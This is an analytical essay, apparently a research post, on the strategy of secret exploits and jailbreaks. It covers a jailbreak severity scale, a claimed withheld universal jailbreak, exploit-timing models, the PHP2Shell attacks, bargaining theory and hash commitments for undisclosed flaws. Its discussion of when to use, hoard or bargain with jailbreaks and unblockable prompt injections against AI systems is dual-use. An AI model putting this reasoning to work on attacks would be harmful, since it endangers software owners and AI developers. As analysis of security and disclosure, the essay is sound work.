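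Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Suppose someone had jailbroken an AI model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool or model could. The jailbreak would have given an attacker something new and very dangerous, so its capability gain would have been high. Now suppose someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw in the same code. Every security scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain and severity are both zero.

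An attacker could still use Log4Shell on a server whose owner never installed the patch, but wouldn't need a jailbroken model to do so.

This example involves two secrets, the software flaw and the jailbreak that finds it, and disclosing them has opposite effects on the score. The jailbreak loses its severity if the flaw becomes public. But if the jailbreak becomes public, it gets the full score for discoverability, whereas one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. The scale measures danger to the public, which can increase while the jailbreak becomes less valuable to its holder.

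Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. In June it argued that Amazon's jailbreak was minor because other models could find the same flaws, and the draft makes that comparison decisive. If Anthropic was right about the other models, Amazon's finding would probably score a 0. The principle is still sensible, since an attacker gains little from jailbreaking one model to get something another provides freely. But it works only if the assessor knows everything the jailbreak can do, and nobody yet knew that about Amazon's technique when the government acted.

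### Pliny's withheld jailbreak

In July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak that he was withholding. Outsiders can't test a jailbreak they haven't seen, so the evidence for it is mostly indirect.

The claim is plausible, because the UK institute has repeatedly found universal jailbreaks within hours and Pliny has a long record of breaking new models. But his announcements aren't always reliable evidence of what he has broken, as the dispute over his June claim about Fable 5 showed. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, he also published what he said were the model's hidden instructions, which Anthropic did not confirm as genuine. Anthropic doesn't consider revealing such instructions a cybersecurity risk, and publishes them itself.

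If the withheld jailbreak exists, Pliny probably reduced its value very little by announcing it. Unlike the site owners who heard the PHP2Shell rumours, AI developers already assume that they have this problem. OpenAI, for example, considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model. Learning that one more person has found one doesn't show a developer what to patch.

A new classifier or model version might block Pliny's jailbreak by accident, and he would have to try it again to find out. On a hosted model, each attempt gives the developer a chance to record the attack and patch the vulnerability.

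## When to use an exploit and when to keep it

Someone who holds a secret exploit has to decide whether to use it now or keep it for later. Using it may alert the target, and then the holder won't have it on a day when it matters more. Keeping it is also risky, because the target may fix the weakness anyway. Axelrod and Iliev (2014) present a small mathematical model of this choice in *Timing of cyber conflict*. They had in mind governments that stockpile software exploits, but the model would work equally well for a jailbreak or an attack on a Go program.

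### The rule

Time passes in equal periods, such as years. In each period the holder sees the current stakes, s, meaning what a successful use would be worth right now. The holder doesn't know what the stakes will be later, only how often high and low ones come up. The model has four other quantities:

- S is stealth, the chance that an exploit used now will still work next period.
- P is persistence, the chance that an exploit left unused now will still work next period.
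- w is the discount factor. If w is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today.
- V is the value of holding a working exploit, before the holder has seen the period's stakes.

A holder who uses the exploit gets s immediately. There is also a chance S of still having it next period, when it will again be worth V, or wV in today's terms. Using it is therefore worth s + wSV. Waiting brings nothing now but leaves a better chance of having the exploit later, so it is worth wPV. The holder should use the exploit when

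s + wSV ≥ wPV

which rearranges to

s ≥ w(P − S)V.

The right-hand side, which I'll call the threshold, T, is the expected loss from using the exploit. Using it lowers the chance of still having it from P to S, and V is what the holder stands to lose. If using an exploit doesn't make it less likely to survive, the threshold is zero and the holder has no reason to wait. Someone attacking a downloaded Go program whose owner never updates it is roughly in this position.

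V depends in turn on the threshold. Let q be the chance that the stakes reach T in a given period, and G the average stakes when they do. Then

V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

and solving for V gives

V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)].

Axelrod and Iliev find the best threshold by trying several values of T in this equation. The best T also satisfies the rule above, so one can solve for T and V together.

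### A worked example

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance of reaching the threshold is then 1 − T, and the average stakes above it are (1 + T)/2. Take w = 0.9, S = 0.3 and P = 0.8. The rule becomes T = 0.45V, and putting that into the equation for V gives

0.225T² − 0.73T + 0.225 = 0.

The solution between 0 and 1 is T ≈ 0.34, which makes V about 0.77. While the exploit works, the holder should use it in roughly the most important two-thirds of periods.

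If the target gets better at finding its own flaws, so that P falls to 0.5, the threshold drops to about 0.13 and the value to 0.70. The table adds two cases with the same stealth and discount factor.

| Persistence (P) | Threshold (T) | Chance that the stakes justify use | Value (V) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 66% | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 87% | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 100% | 0.68 |

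In this example, faster independent patching makes early use more attractive and lowers the exploit's value, mostly by reducing the gain from waiting for the right moment. The value never falls below 0.68, because a holder who uses the exploit in every period gets that much whatever the persistence is. Choosing the right moment adds about 12% to this when P is 0.8 and less than 2% when P is 0.5.

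Axelrod and Iliev apply the same reasoning to the market for software exploits. As more people hunt for flaws, each unused exploit is less likely to stay secret, so its holder uses it sooner and buyers pay less for it.

Better detection has the opposite effect on timing. If the target notices every attack and patches at once, S is zero. With P back at 0.8, the threshold then rises to about 0.43 and the exploit's value falls to 0.59. AI tools that search for flaws and AI tools that watch for attacks therefore both reduce the exploit's value, but the first should push holders towards early use and the second towards waiting.

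### Rare, high stakes

If the stakes are always the same, the holder never gains by waiting. Always using the exploit yields s/(1 − wS) in total, so the threshold for using it is w(P − S)s/(1 − wS). This is below s whenever wP is less than 1. Criminals who sell stolen card numbers face roughly constant stakes, and Axelrod and Iliev would expect them to use an exploit as soon as they can and for as long as they can.

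Waiting is most useful when a few occasions matter far more than the rest. Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die whose roll sets the stakes. If the stakes run from 1 to 6, and S, P and w are as in the first example, the holder should use the exploit on a roll of 3 or higher. If the stakes double with each number, from 1 to 32, the holder should wait for a 5 or a 6. International crises are more like the second die, so a government that has suffered no serious attacks in quiet years can't conclude that its rivals are unable to attack.

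Axelrod and Iliev's rule gives opposite answers in two of their cases. One is the Stuxnet worm, which relied on four secret software flaws to damage centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. They infer that its persistence was low, since a patch for one flaw could have spoiled the attack. Its stealth was good (it went undetected for 17 months) and the stakes were high, so under their model, it was best used immediately, as it apparently was.

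The other case is from 2010, when China abruptly halted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat. China supplied 97% of the world's exports, and other countries had been happy to depend on it for years. The halt was impossible to hide. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved the halt for a more important dispute.

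These cases are better as illustrations of the model than as tests of it, because the two researchers made rough judgements of its inputs after they knew how each case had turned out.

### Where the model is too simple

The model assumes a single holder. A holder can allow for rivals by assuming a lower P, but this doesn't work if the rivals are making the same calculation. Suppose two parties hold the same exploit and face separate stakes, and its chance of surviving a period falls from 0.8 to 0.3 if either or both use it. If the rival follows the model's threshold of 0.34, it will use the exploit in 66% of periods, which cuts the exploit's chance of surviving a period in which the first party waits to about 0.47. The first party's best threshold is then about 0.11. The rival can work this out and lower its own threshold, and so on until neither waits. Each ends up with an exploit worth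 0.68, compared with 0.77 for a sole holder. AI agents that find the same weaknesses might have the same reason to act early.

Axelrod and Iliev also assume that the holder knows P and S. In the example with evenly spread stakes, a holder who believes P is 0.8 when it is really 0.5 loses only about 5% of the exploit's value, and one who makes the opposite mistake loses about the same. In the doubling die example, a holder who makes the first mistake loses 12% and would do better to ignore the stakes and use the exploit every time.

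I think the most doubtful assumption is that the target doesn't react to the holder's silence. If an expected attack never comes, the target may decide that the holder has nothing and relax, or suspect that the holder is saving something and search harder, so P could rise or fall. The target can also see a crisis coming and check its systems beforehand, which would make the exploit most likely to fail in the crisis the holder was saving it for.

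Finally, the model treats a lost exploit as gone for good, whereas attackers on Go programs and chatbots have often found replacements. Suppose the holder can always make another at a cost c, which is less than V. Losing the exploit then costs only c, and the rule becomes

s ≥ w(P − S)c.

With c = 0.2 and the original numbers, the threshold falls from 0.34 to 0.09. An expert team that can replace a universal jailbreak in a few hours therefore has little reason to save it.

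### How long secret software flaws have lasted

Nobody has measured persistence for jailbreaks as researchers have for ordinary software. The best-known software figures come from Ablon's study of an exploit group whose exploits lasted 6.9 years on average. If the risk of losing an exploit is the same every year, that average gives a yearly P of about 0.87. Ablon also estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the group's flaws in a typical year, which would make P about 0.94. Over the full 14 years, they found 40%.

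On either figure, a single secret flaw was quite safe to keep for another year. An attack that needs several flaws at once is less likely to last that long. If it needs four and they fail independently, its yearly persistence is between 0.56 and 0.79, so there may have been less pressure to use Stuxnet quickly than Axelrod and Iliev supposed.

The averages don't help much with a particular exploit. Ablon found no characteristic that reliably marked a flaw as long-lived or short-lived, though the sample may have been too small to reveal one. Exploits the group bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the data are sparse and may be unrepresentative. The data also record only discoveries that became public, so a flaw that a rival found and kept quiet about would still count as secret.

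In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris looked at more than 2,600 flaws reported to software developers and counted those that at least two finders had reported independently.

| Software | Share of flaws found more than once |
|---|---:|
| Chrome | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 14.0% |
| Android | 21.9% |
| Whole dataset | 12.7% |

These aren't yearly rates, so they can't be used directly in the model as 1 − P. They also cover flaws that people wanted fixed, while Ablon studied flaws that a professional group wanted to exploit. The two groups may search in different ways and find different flaws.

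For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report. This may be because a new tool or idea leads several people to the same flaw at once. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for three years until two teams found it within days of each other. But part of the pattern probably comes from how Herr and colleagues measured it, since people stop reporting a flaw once a patch is out.

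### What AI has changed

Comparable figures for 2026 are hard to find, so we can't say how far AI has lowered P. The clearest evidence comes from individual cases. According to Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), AI discovered the two PHP flaws of October 2026. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists every version from PHP 5.4.0 to 8.5.11 as affected. PHP 5.4 came out in 2012, so human reviewers had about 14 years to find and fix these flaws in code that anyone could read.

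An attacker who had found these flaws in, say, 2018 would have had good reason to expect several more years of secrecy, but by 2026 would have been wrong to expect that. If AI searches cut the yearly persistence of a typical flaw from 0.9 to 0.5, the threshold in the worked example would fall from 0.44 to 0.13. The numbers are illustrative, but the direction seems right for old flaws in popular software, especially if many people search the same code with similar models.

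It may not be right for every flaw. Once AI tools have removed the flaws they find easily, those that remain could be unusually hard to find and so unusually persistent. Lohn (2025) reviews the main arguments about whether AI will favour attackers or defenders in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* and concludes that there is no single answer.

### After disclosure, before the patch is installed

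In Axelrod and Iliev's model, an exploit either works or doesn't. But a disclosed exploit against ordinary software can keep working on some machines for years, because each owner has to install the patch separately. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study in which about 30% of disclosed flaws were still unpatched after a month.

*The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* treats this as a steady decay. If owners patch at a constant rate λ, the share of systems still open after time t is

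e^(−λt).

If 30% of vulnerable machines are still open to the exploit after one month, and patching continues at the same rate, 9% will be open after two months and under 3% after three. The attacker's income falls in proportion, until building an exploit for a newer flaw is worth the effort. In practice, more machines than this probably stay open in later months, since some owners never patch.

The exploit's remaining value to its original holder depends on the target. A criminal who will rob anybody can keep using it on the 30% of systems that are slow to patch, but it stops being useful to a spy who needs to get into one well-run ministry once that ministry installs the patch. Meanwhile, newcomers can increase the exploit's total use even as the number of vulnerable systems falls.

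### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP2Shell gained users in this way, some of them before the patch. Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October, according to a statement quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). It isn't clear whether that attacker found the flaws independently or learned of them from a leak.

The PHP team scheduled its emergency patch for 14:00 UTC on 21 October. A scheduled patch brings P close to zero for any target that will install it promptly, so a holder who follows the rule should attack before then, almost regardless of the stakes. OffSeq, which runs decoy servers to attract attackers, received its first request resembling the exploit about 16 hours before the patch. The timing fits the rule, but leaked details could explain it just as well.

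Many more attackers joined in afterwards. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) reported that attempts had reached the millions by the next day. A day after that, *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that operators of Mirai, malware that takes over large numbers of devices, were trying the attack too.

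Very few of the attempts seem to have worked. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counts 209,276 attempts against its own sensors between 21 and 28 October, and only two confirmed successes, both on the 28th from the same address. These figures don't give a success rate for real servers, because a sensor may not run software that the exploit can break. One obstacle was address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which shuffles where things are stored in memory so that an attacker can't easily predict their locations. Researchers had shown a way round it by 23 October.

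So owners had to install the patch before attackers could turn the publicly known weakness into a reliable exploit. In Ablon's data, developing such an exploit took a median of 22 days. That gives careful owners a reasonable chance, but it doesn't help those who can't patch. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that PHP 8.1 and older versions got no official release with the fix, and Arghire reports that many servers run outdated versions. OffSeq lists source-code fixes for three of the older versions, but an owner would have to find and apply them.

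Irei asks whether the PHP alarm was a real emergency or an overreaction. It seems to have been a real emergency that did limited damage in its first week. Although the success rate on decoys was low, by 28 October attackers had also compromised 24 firewalls and reached a network linked to the US government, according to Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*. The low numbers may also be partly due to the alarm itself, since government agencies across Europe took websites offline as a precaution.

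Disclosing one exploit can also endanger others like it. Two days after the emergency patch, PHP warned of another way to run code on a server, which affected only unusual configurations. The Hacker News' *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk* (2026) reports that PHP left the fix for its next routine release and advised server owners to turn off a feature called session upload progress in the meantime. People had already recommended the same step as a stopgap against PHP2Shell. Someone with several exploits for neighbouring parts of a program should therefore treat them all as at risk when deciding whether to use one.

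### Centrally hosted models

A hosted chatbot has almost no interval of this kind, because one change by the developer covers every user. The share of vulnerable systems drops from 100% to roughly zero at once instead of decaying over months. More people can start using a published jailbreak until the developer deploys the patch, but after that its holder can't rely on anyone being slow to update.

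## Why an exploit is hard to bargain with

The holder of an exploit can try to profit from it without attacking, by using it as leverage for a better settlement in a dispute. This could suit both sides, since each would lose something in an attack. But the holder first has to convince the target that the exploit is real, without revealing enough for the target to patch it.

### Why rational opponents ever fight

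In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. Each side's belief that war was a gamble worth taking doesn't explain why they failed to find a deal that both preferred to the gamble.

A deal that both sides prefer to fighting should nearly always exist. Suppose the prize is worth 1, A wins a fight with probability p, and fighting itself causes losses of a to A and b to B. A expects p − a from a fight, so it should accept any larger share. B expects 1 − p − b, so it should give A any share smaller than p + b. The bargaining range therefore runs from p − a to p + b, and its width is a + b, the combined loss from fighting.

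This assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the sides can divide the prize. Fearon doubts that many wars happen because the prize is truly indivisible, since one side can usually compensate the other with money or a concession elsewhere. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out building contracts instead of fighting over them.

He finds two better explanations. The sides may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may not trust each other to keep a deal. Each side wants good terms, so it has a reason to exaggerate its strength or, if surprise matters, to hide it. Without such a reason, two sides that wanted to avoid a war could resolve their ignorance by telling each other what they know.

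### A worked example

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100, and a fight would cost each of them 10. A wins half the time without an exploit and 80% of the time with one. A knows whether it has an exploit, while B thinks the probability that it does is q. B makes one final offer, and A either accepts it or fights.

Without an exploit, A expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from a fight, so it will accept 40. With one it expects 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 and will accept nothing less. B expects 40 from fighting an A without an exploit and only 10 from fighting an A with one. B has two sensible offers:

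| B's offer to A | If A has no exploit | If A has an exploit | What B expects overall |
|---:|---|---|---:|
| 70 | A accepts and B keeps 30 | A accepts and B keeps 30 | 30 |
| 40 | A accepts and B keeps 60 | A fights and B expects 10 | 60 − 50q |

(The last figure is 60(1 − q) + 10q. An offer between 40 and 70 costs B more than 40 without preventing any more fights, and an offer below 40 starts a fight with everyone.)

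B does better by offering 40 whenever 60 − 50q is more than 30, or q is below 0.6. For example, if B puts the chance of an exploit at 30%, it offers 40, expects 45 on average and accepts a 30% risk of conflict. That is reasonable given what B knows, but if A does have the exploit, the two sides fight and lose 20 between them, although both would have preferred any settlement that gave A between 70 and 90.

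If B's beliefs are accurate, the risk of conflict rises with q until q reaches 0.6, when B starts offering 70 and the risk drops to zero. A target that is moderately worried about an exploit can therefore be more likely to end up in conflict than one that is very worried.

The exploit's holder ends up with 70 whether it accepts that amount or fights for it. B bears the whole loss from its own ignorance, because the right to make a final offer lets B keep everything the two sides save by not fighting. If they split that saving equally instead, a fully informed B would give 80 to an A with the exploit and 50 to an A without it.

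### Bare claims

An A with no exploit gains the most from B's fear of one. If B offered 70 to anyone who claimed to have an exploit, an A without one would make the claim too and get 70 instead of 40. B can work this out, so it learns nothing from the claim and q doesn't change. Fearon proves more generally that if talk has no direct effect on either side's payoffs, the side making the demand will demand the same thing whatever it hears (unless it chooses its demand at random), and the risk of war won't change.

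He gives an example from the weeks before the First World War. On 18 July 1914 the German secretary of state predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it made little impression on German leaders, who knew that Russia would have had reason to give the same warning if it were bluffing.

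A good reputation can help if the parties deal with each other repeatedly. A hacker who has produced working jailbreaks before is more believable than a stranger.

The holder could also back its claim by giving up something of value. Spending money wouldn't work in the example, even if the two sides split the saving from peace equally. If believed, the holder would get 80 instead of the 70 it could get by fighting, a gain of only 10. A bluffer would gain 30, from 50 to 80, so it would be willing to spend more than the holder.

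Fearon points out that a credible signal must be something a weaker party might not want to send, such as an action that creates a real risk of war. A bluffer fears that risk more than a real holder does because it would do worse in a fight. But in the example, a bluffer gets 80 if the bluff works, 40 if it leads to a fight, and a certain 50 if it doesn't bluff. The chance of a fight would therefore have to be at least 75% to deter it, and with a risk that high, signaling might be little better for A than fighting.

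### Proof that leads to a patch

A full demonstration rules out bluffing, because nobody can demonstrate an exploit they don't have. But B can then study the exploit and patch the weakness. If B does, A's chance of winning goes back to 0.5 and B offers 40, at least 30 less than A deserved before the demonstration.

Japan had a similar problem in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan and refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought his side had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. The Japanese had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than the Russians had about Japanese forces, and they knew how far their own army had improved. Most historians who have studied the case think Japan would have compromised. But, as Fearon notes, the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims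 about the army's quality, and explaining the plan of attack could have made the plan less likely to work.

How much A loses by proving it has the exploit depends on how well the target can respond. Suppose a partly effective patch leaves A with a chance p′ of winning, between 0.5 and 0.8. If the sides split the saving from peace equally, A can settle for 100p′ after the proof. Since A could get 70 by keeping quiet and fighting, the proof is worthwhile only if p′ is above 0.7, which means more than two-thirds of A's 30-point advantage has to survive the patch.

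If both sides would lose equally by fighting and would split the gains from a deal equally, A should give proof only if it would lose less from the patch than from fighting. A state facing a ruinous war might therefore reveal even a fairly fragile capability. A criminal who can attack from a safe distance and lose little by it has much less reason to. If B can make a final offer, A never gains from a proof that weakens it at all, because B will offer only what A could get by fighting after the patch.

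### What silence reveals

Parties with private information often reveal it even though nobody forces them to. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why in 1981, using the example of a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it to buyers.

The same argument works for a tank force. Suppose B doesn't know how many tanks A has. Depending on the number, an informed B would settle for giving A 50, 60, 70 or 80, and B thinks these four cases are equally likely. A can parade its tanks at no cost, and B knows this. Secrecy then unravels in steps:

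1. If everyone stayed silent, B would treat A as an average case, worth 65. An A worth 70 or 80 would do better to hold a parade.
2. B then knows that a silent A is worth only 50 or 60, and treats it as worth 55. An A worth 60 now holds a parade too.
3. Only an A worth 50 is left, so B knows exactly what silence means.

*Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey, 2015) describes a commander who used this reasoning in the American Civil War. In September 1862, a Confederate army of about 24,000 surrounded a much smaller Union force at Munfordville, Kentucky. The Union commander, John Wilder, had already heard several demands for surrender and suspected a bluff. He replied that if the Confederates were as strong as they said, they should not object to his looking. They let him ride along their lines and count the guns, and he surrendered without another battle.

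The Confederates lost nothing by letting Wilder count their guns, because he couldn't do anything about them. If they had been relying on a gap in his defences, showing it to him would have let him close it.

The unravelling argument therefore fails for an exploit that the target can quickly patch. The strongest A would get 80 from an informed B that couldn't patch, but once B has patched, that A gets no more than one that never had an exploit. It therefore stays silent, and B can't treat silence as a sign of weakness. An A with no exploit can't resolve B's uncertainty either, because it has no practical way to prove that it isn't hiding one.

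The argument partly holds if the exploit would stay mostly effective after disclosure. In the example, a holder that kept more than two-thirds of its advantage would want to reveal the exploit, and B could then infer something from silence.

### Choosing to keep a rival guessing

So far B's uncertainty has been a given. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) shows that states may create it themselves. In its models, two states start with no private information and invest in military strength before they bargain. Each has reason to keep the other uncertain about how much it has built, even though this creates a risk of war.

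A small change to the example shows how this can happen. Suppose A can develop an exploit in secret at a cost of 6. If B were sure that A hadn't, it would offer 40, and A would gain by developing one and fighting for 70. If B were sure that A had, it would offer 70, and A could save the 6 by not bothering. Neither belief can last. The only stable outcome is for both sides to be unpredictable:

- A develops the exploit 60% of the time, which makes B's two offers equally good.
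- B offers 70 in 80% of cases and 40 in the rest, so that A expects 64 whether or not it develops the exploit.

They fight when A has the exploit and B makes the low offer, which happens 12% of the time. If developing the exploit cost 15 instead of 6, B would offer 70 only half the time, and the risk of conflict would rise to 30%. Above a cost of 30, A would never develop the exploit, so there would be no conflict. In this example, raising the cost of the exploit raises the risk of conflict until the exploit is no longer worth developing.

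Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026), in *Learning When to Fight*, find a similar pattern when a state pays to discover how strong it already is, for instance through secret exercises or weapons tests. If learning costs too much, the state doesn't do it and peace holds. If it costs very little, the state always learns its strength, and its rival takes this into account when making an offer. The risk of war is highest when the cost is in between, because the rival can't tell whether the state has learned its strength.

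They also find that hard bargaining encourages the search. A state offered barely enough to accept has the most to gain from finding out whether it could do better by fighting. The same should apply to someone deciding whether to look for an exploit. The search can also make peace more likely by showing a state that it is weaker than it had hoped and should accept a poor offer.

Secrecy in Meirowitz and Sartori's model depends on states having no good way to prove their strength. Lindsey notes that the result is peaceful when they let states reveal their strength perfectly. In his own model, some states still choose to fight even though they can freely reveal everything and be believed.

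In Lindsey's model, an attacker has two plans and the defender must choose which to guard against. Suppose one plan is clearly better. It succeeds 60% of the time if the defender guards against the other plan, and 30% of the time if the defender guards against this one. The prize is again worth 100, and each side loses 10 by fighting. An attacker that reveals its plan can settle for 30. If it keeps the plan secret and fights, it expects 50 if it surprises the defender and 20 if it doesn't. It should therefore fight if it thinks the chance of surprise is more than one in three.

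Lindsey illustrates this with the Gulf War of 1991. American planners expected about 10,000 casualties from a direct assault on Iraqi forces in Kuwait. Iraq thought it could inflict several thousand casualties and that the United States would then negotiate. The Americans secretly planned to go around the Iraqi forces through the desert to the west, at an expected cost of 3,000 to 5,000 casualties. They could have shown Iraq that this was possible, because most of their satellite navigation receivers were commercial models and Iraq controlled the desert and could have sent vehicles to test the route. But Iraq could then have moved its best troops to block it. The case fits the model well, although it doesn't show whether Iraq would have withdrawn if it had known about the plan.

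A weak attacker can also gain if the defender overestimates it. In 1756 Britain kept ships and troops at home because it feared a French invasion across the Channel, though France had no troop transports in the Channel ports. France took the British island of Minorca instead. Similarly, a rumour about an exploit that doesn't exist could lead a target to guard the wrong part of its system. Lindsey shows that overestimating an opponent can make a state easier to attack, whereas in ordinary bargaining models it only makes the state more generous.

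### Deals that outlast the exploit

Suppose B learns everything about the exploit, so that neither side has private information. The two may still fight because they cannot commit to a deal, which is Fearon's other explanation for war.

Suppose A and B are competing for a prize worth 100 a year for two years, and one fight now would decide who gets it in both years. B knows exactly how A's exploit works but needs a year to patch it. If A fights now, it has a 0.8 chance of winning and expects 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 after the cost of fighting. If A waits, its chance of winning falls to 0.5, and B will offer it only 40 in the second year. Even if B gave A the entire prize in the first year, A would get only 140 in total, so it fights now.

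A deal that gave A 80 each year would be better for both. A would get 160 in total, and B would get 40 instead of the 30 it expects from fighting. But B has no reason to keep giving A 80 once the patch is in place. Fearon explains preventive wars the same way. A declining state may attack a rising rival because it fears the terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect the rival ever to attack.

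The same problem makes it hard to trade a demonstration for a promise. B could promise to pay well and leave the weakness unpatched, but after seeing the exploit it would rather patch it and pay less. An outside authority that could enforce the promise would help, as would an arrangement that releases the information only after B has committed itself.

### When states reveal secret capabilities

Governments do sometimes reveal capabilities that depend on secrecy. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) compares the problem to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but doesn't tell anyone in time. That machine would have worked just as well if everyone had known about it, whereas a real secret capability might become less effective once revealed.

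Long combines the pair's two conditions for revealing a capability, having an alternative and facing a rival that can't easily respond, in International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), a podcast episode:

| | The rival can fix the weakness easily | The rival would need a long time |
|---|---|---|
| The capability is unique | Keep it secret | Depends on the case |
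| The state has alternatives | Depends on the case | Reveal it if useful |

An American electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING seems to belong in the top left. East German intelligence sources described it in the early 1980s as a way to interfere with Soviet military command, including control of nuclear weapons. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, and the United States didn't tell them about the programme. But in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the United States published intercepted Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying. The United States had other sources of intelligence, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change to their procedures.

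Both of Green and Long's variables affect p′, which in the earlier example is how much of an advantage survives disclosure. A slow repair keeps p′ high for longer, and a state with a second method can use it after the rival blocks the first.

Their main case is the American effort to track Soviet submarines carrying nuclear missiles. In the 1960s these submarines had to cross the Atlantic to get within range of the United States. Long and Green's earlier article *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* describes how the Americans found them with a network of underwater microphones that could detect a submarine hundreds of miles away. American submarines then followed the Soviet ones, sometimes for an entire patrol. They followed so closely that there were at least three collisions in 1970.

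The United States kept its ability to track Soviet submarines secret because tracking gave it unusually good warning of Soviet intentions, and it expected the Soviets to respond if they found out. They learned of it from a spy ring led by John Walker, an American naval officer. The Soviet Union then developed longer-range missiles and kept its submarines close to home, where its forces could protect them. The United States took years to recover part of what it had lost.

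By the 1980s American officials were much more open. In 1985 the navy secretary, John Lehman, said publicly that American submarines would attack Soviet missile submarines in the first five minutes of a war. According to Long, the navy had become confident that the Soviets would find it very hard to build quieter submarines, even if they knew a lot about how the Americans tracked them. One former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb.

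The change fits their theory, but it is a single case. The Soviets had also already learned a good deal from the spies, so openness probably gave away less than it would have in the 1960s. Long's view that the policy was fairly effective is hard to test, because the Soviet Union had many other reasons to give up competing.

Long thinks disclosure is most useful in prolonged peacetime rivalries, when it can change what a rival decides to build. In a crisis, it may only postpone the dispute. The rival might back down, fix the weakness and reopen the dispute two years later, unless the disclosing state has secured something permanent in the meantime. Jensen is more positive about disclosure in crises, arguing in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* that revealing a secret capability can sometimes replace military action or make brinkmanship less risky.

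Secrecy also has a military disadvantage. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that forces unable to practise with a secret weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly or find that it doesn't work. The holder of an untested exploit has the same problem. A may believe that its chance of winning is 0.8 when a recent update has reduced it to 0.5, in which case it will reject offers it should accept.

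Long uses software exploits as an example of capabilities that are especially hard to talk about, since the target may need to change only a few lines of code to block them. Exploits against AI systems vary more in how much leverage is lost by revealing them. An expert team that can soon find another jailbreak loses little by revealing one, but a small group that found its only jailbreak by luck would lose nearly all its leverage. The easiest attacks to bargain with would be those, such as some prompt injections, that a target can't block even after seeing how they work.

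## Proving that an exploit exists without giving it away

In the bargaining example, B can make a fair offer without seeing A's exploit, because it only needs to know that A would win 80% of the time. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022), a series of essays on conflict between advanced AI systems, separates the odds of winning from the secret behind them. If A could prove its odds without revealing the exploit, B would have much less information to help it write a patch.

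### Publishing a hash

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. Anyone with the file can compute the hash quickly, but in practice nobody can work back from the hash to the file, or find two files with the same hash. An organization that has found an exploit can write it up, publish the hash of the write-up today and release the write-up next year. Anyone can then hash the write-up and check that the result matches the published hash, which confirms that the organization already had the write-up when it published the hash.

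Anthropic did this in April 2026, after its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in other people's software. More than 99% were still unpatched, so the company couldn't describe them. Instead, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) included 15 hashes of documents about attacks on web browsers, a way past a smartphone's lock screen, and other exploits. Carlini and colleagues promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

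Until the hashed files are revealed, a hash proves almost nothing. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the files could be empty. Someone without an exploit can publish a hash as easily as someone with one, so until then B should give the hash no more weight than an unsupported claim.

The hash itself reveals almost nothing, as long as A adds some random characters to the file so that B can't check guesses about its contents against the hash. The description that comes with the hash reveals more, because a phone maker that hears about a lock screen bypass knows which part of its software to search.

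Anthropic (2026) has since built a public ledger, which held 7,349 hashes on 2 November. An entry shows only the hash and a date until the company has reported the flaw. It then shows the severity, and finally the project and the kind of bug. The date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash, so a sceptic would need a copy of the ledger saved at the time to check it. Withdrawn entries stay on the list. Otherwise, someone could publish a thousand guesses and later reveal only the correct ones.

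If A has several exploits, it can make its hashes more convincing by letting B choose which to open. Suppose A publishes ten hashes and B picks three at random. If only five were of real exploits, the chance that all three picks would be real is 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8, or about 8%. Three real exploits would be good evidence that A has more. But B can patch those three, and the patches may also block some of the others if they rely on similar weaknesses.

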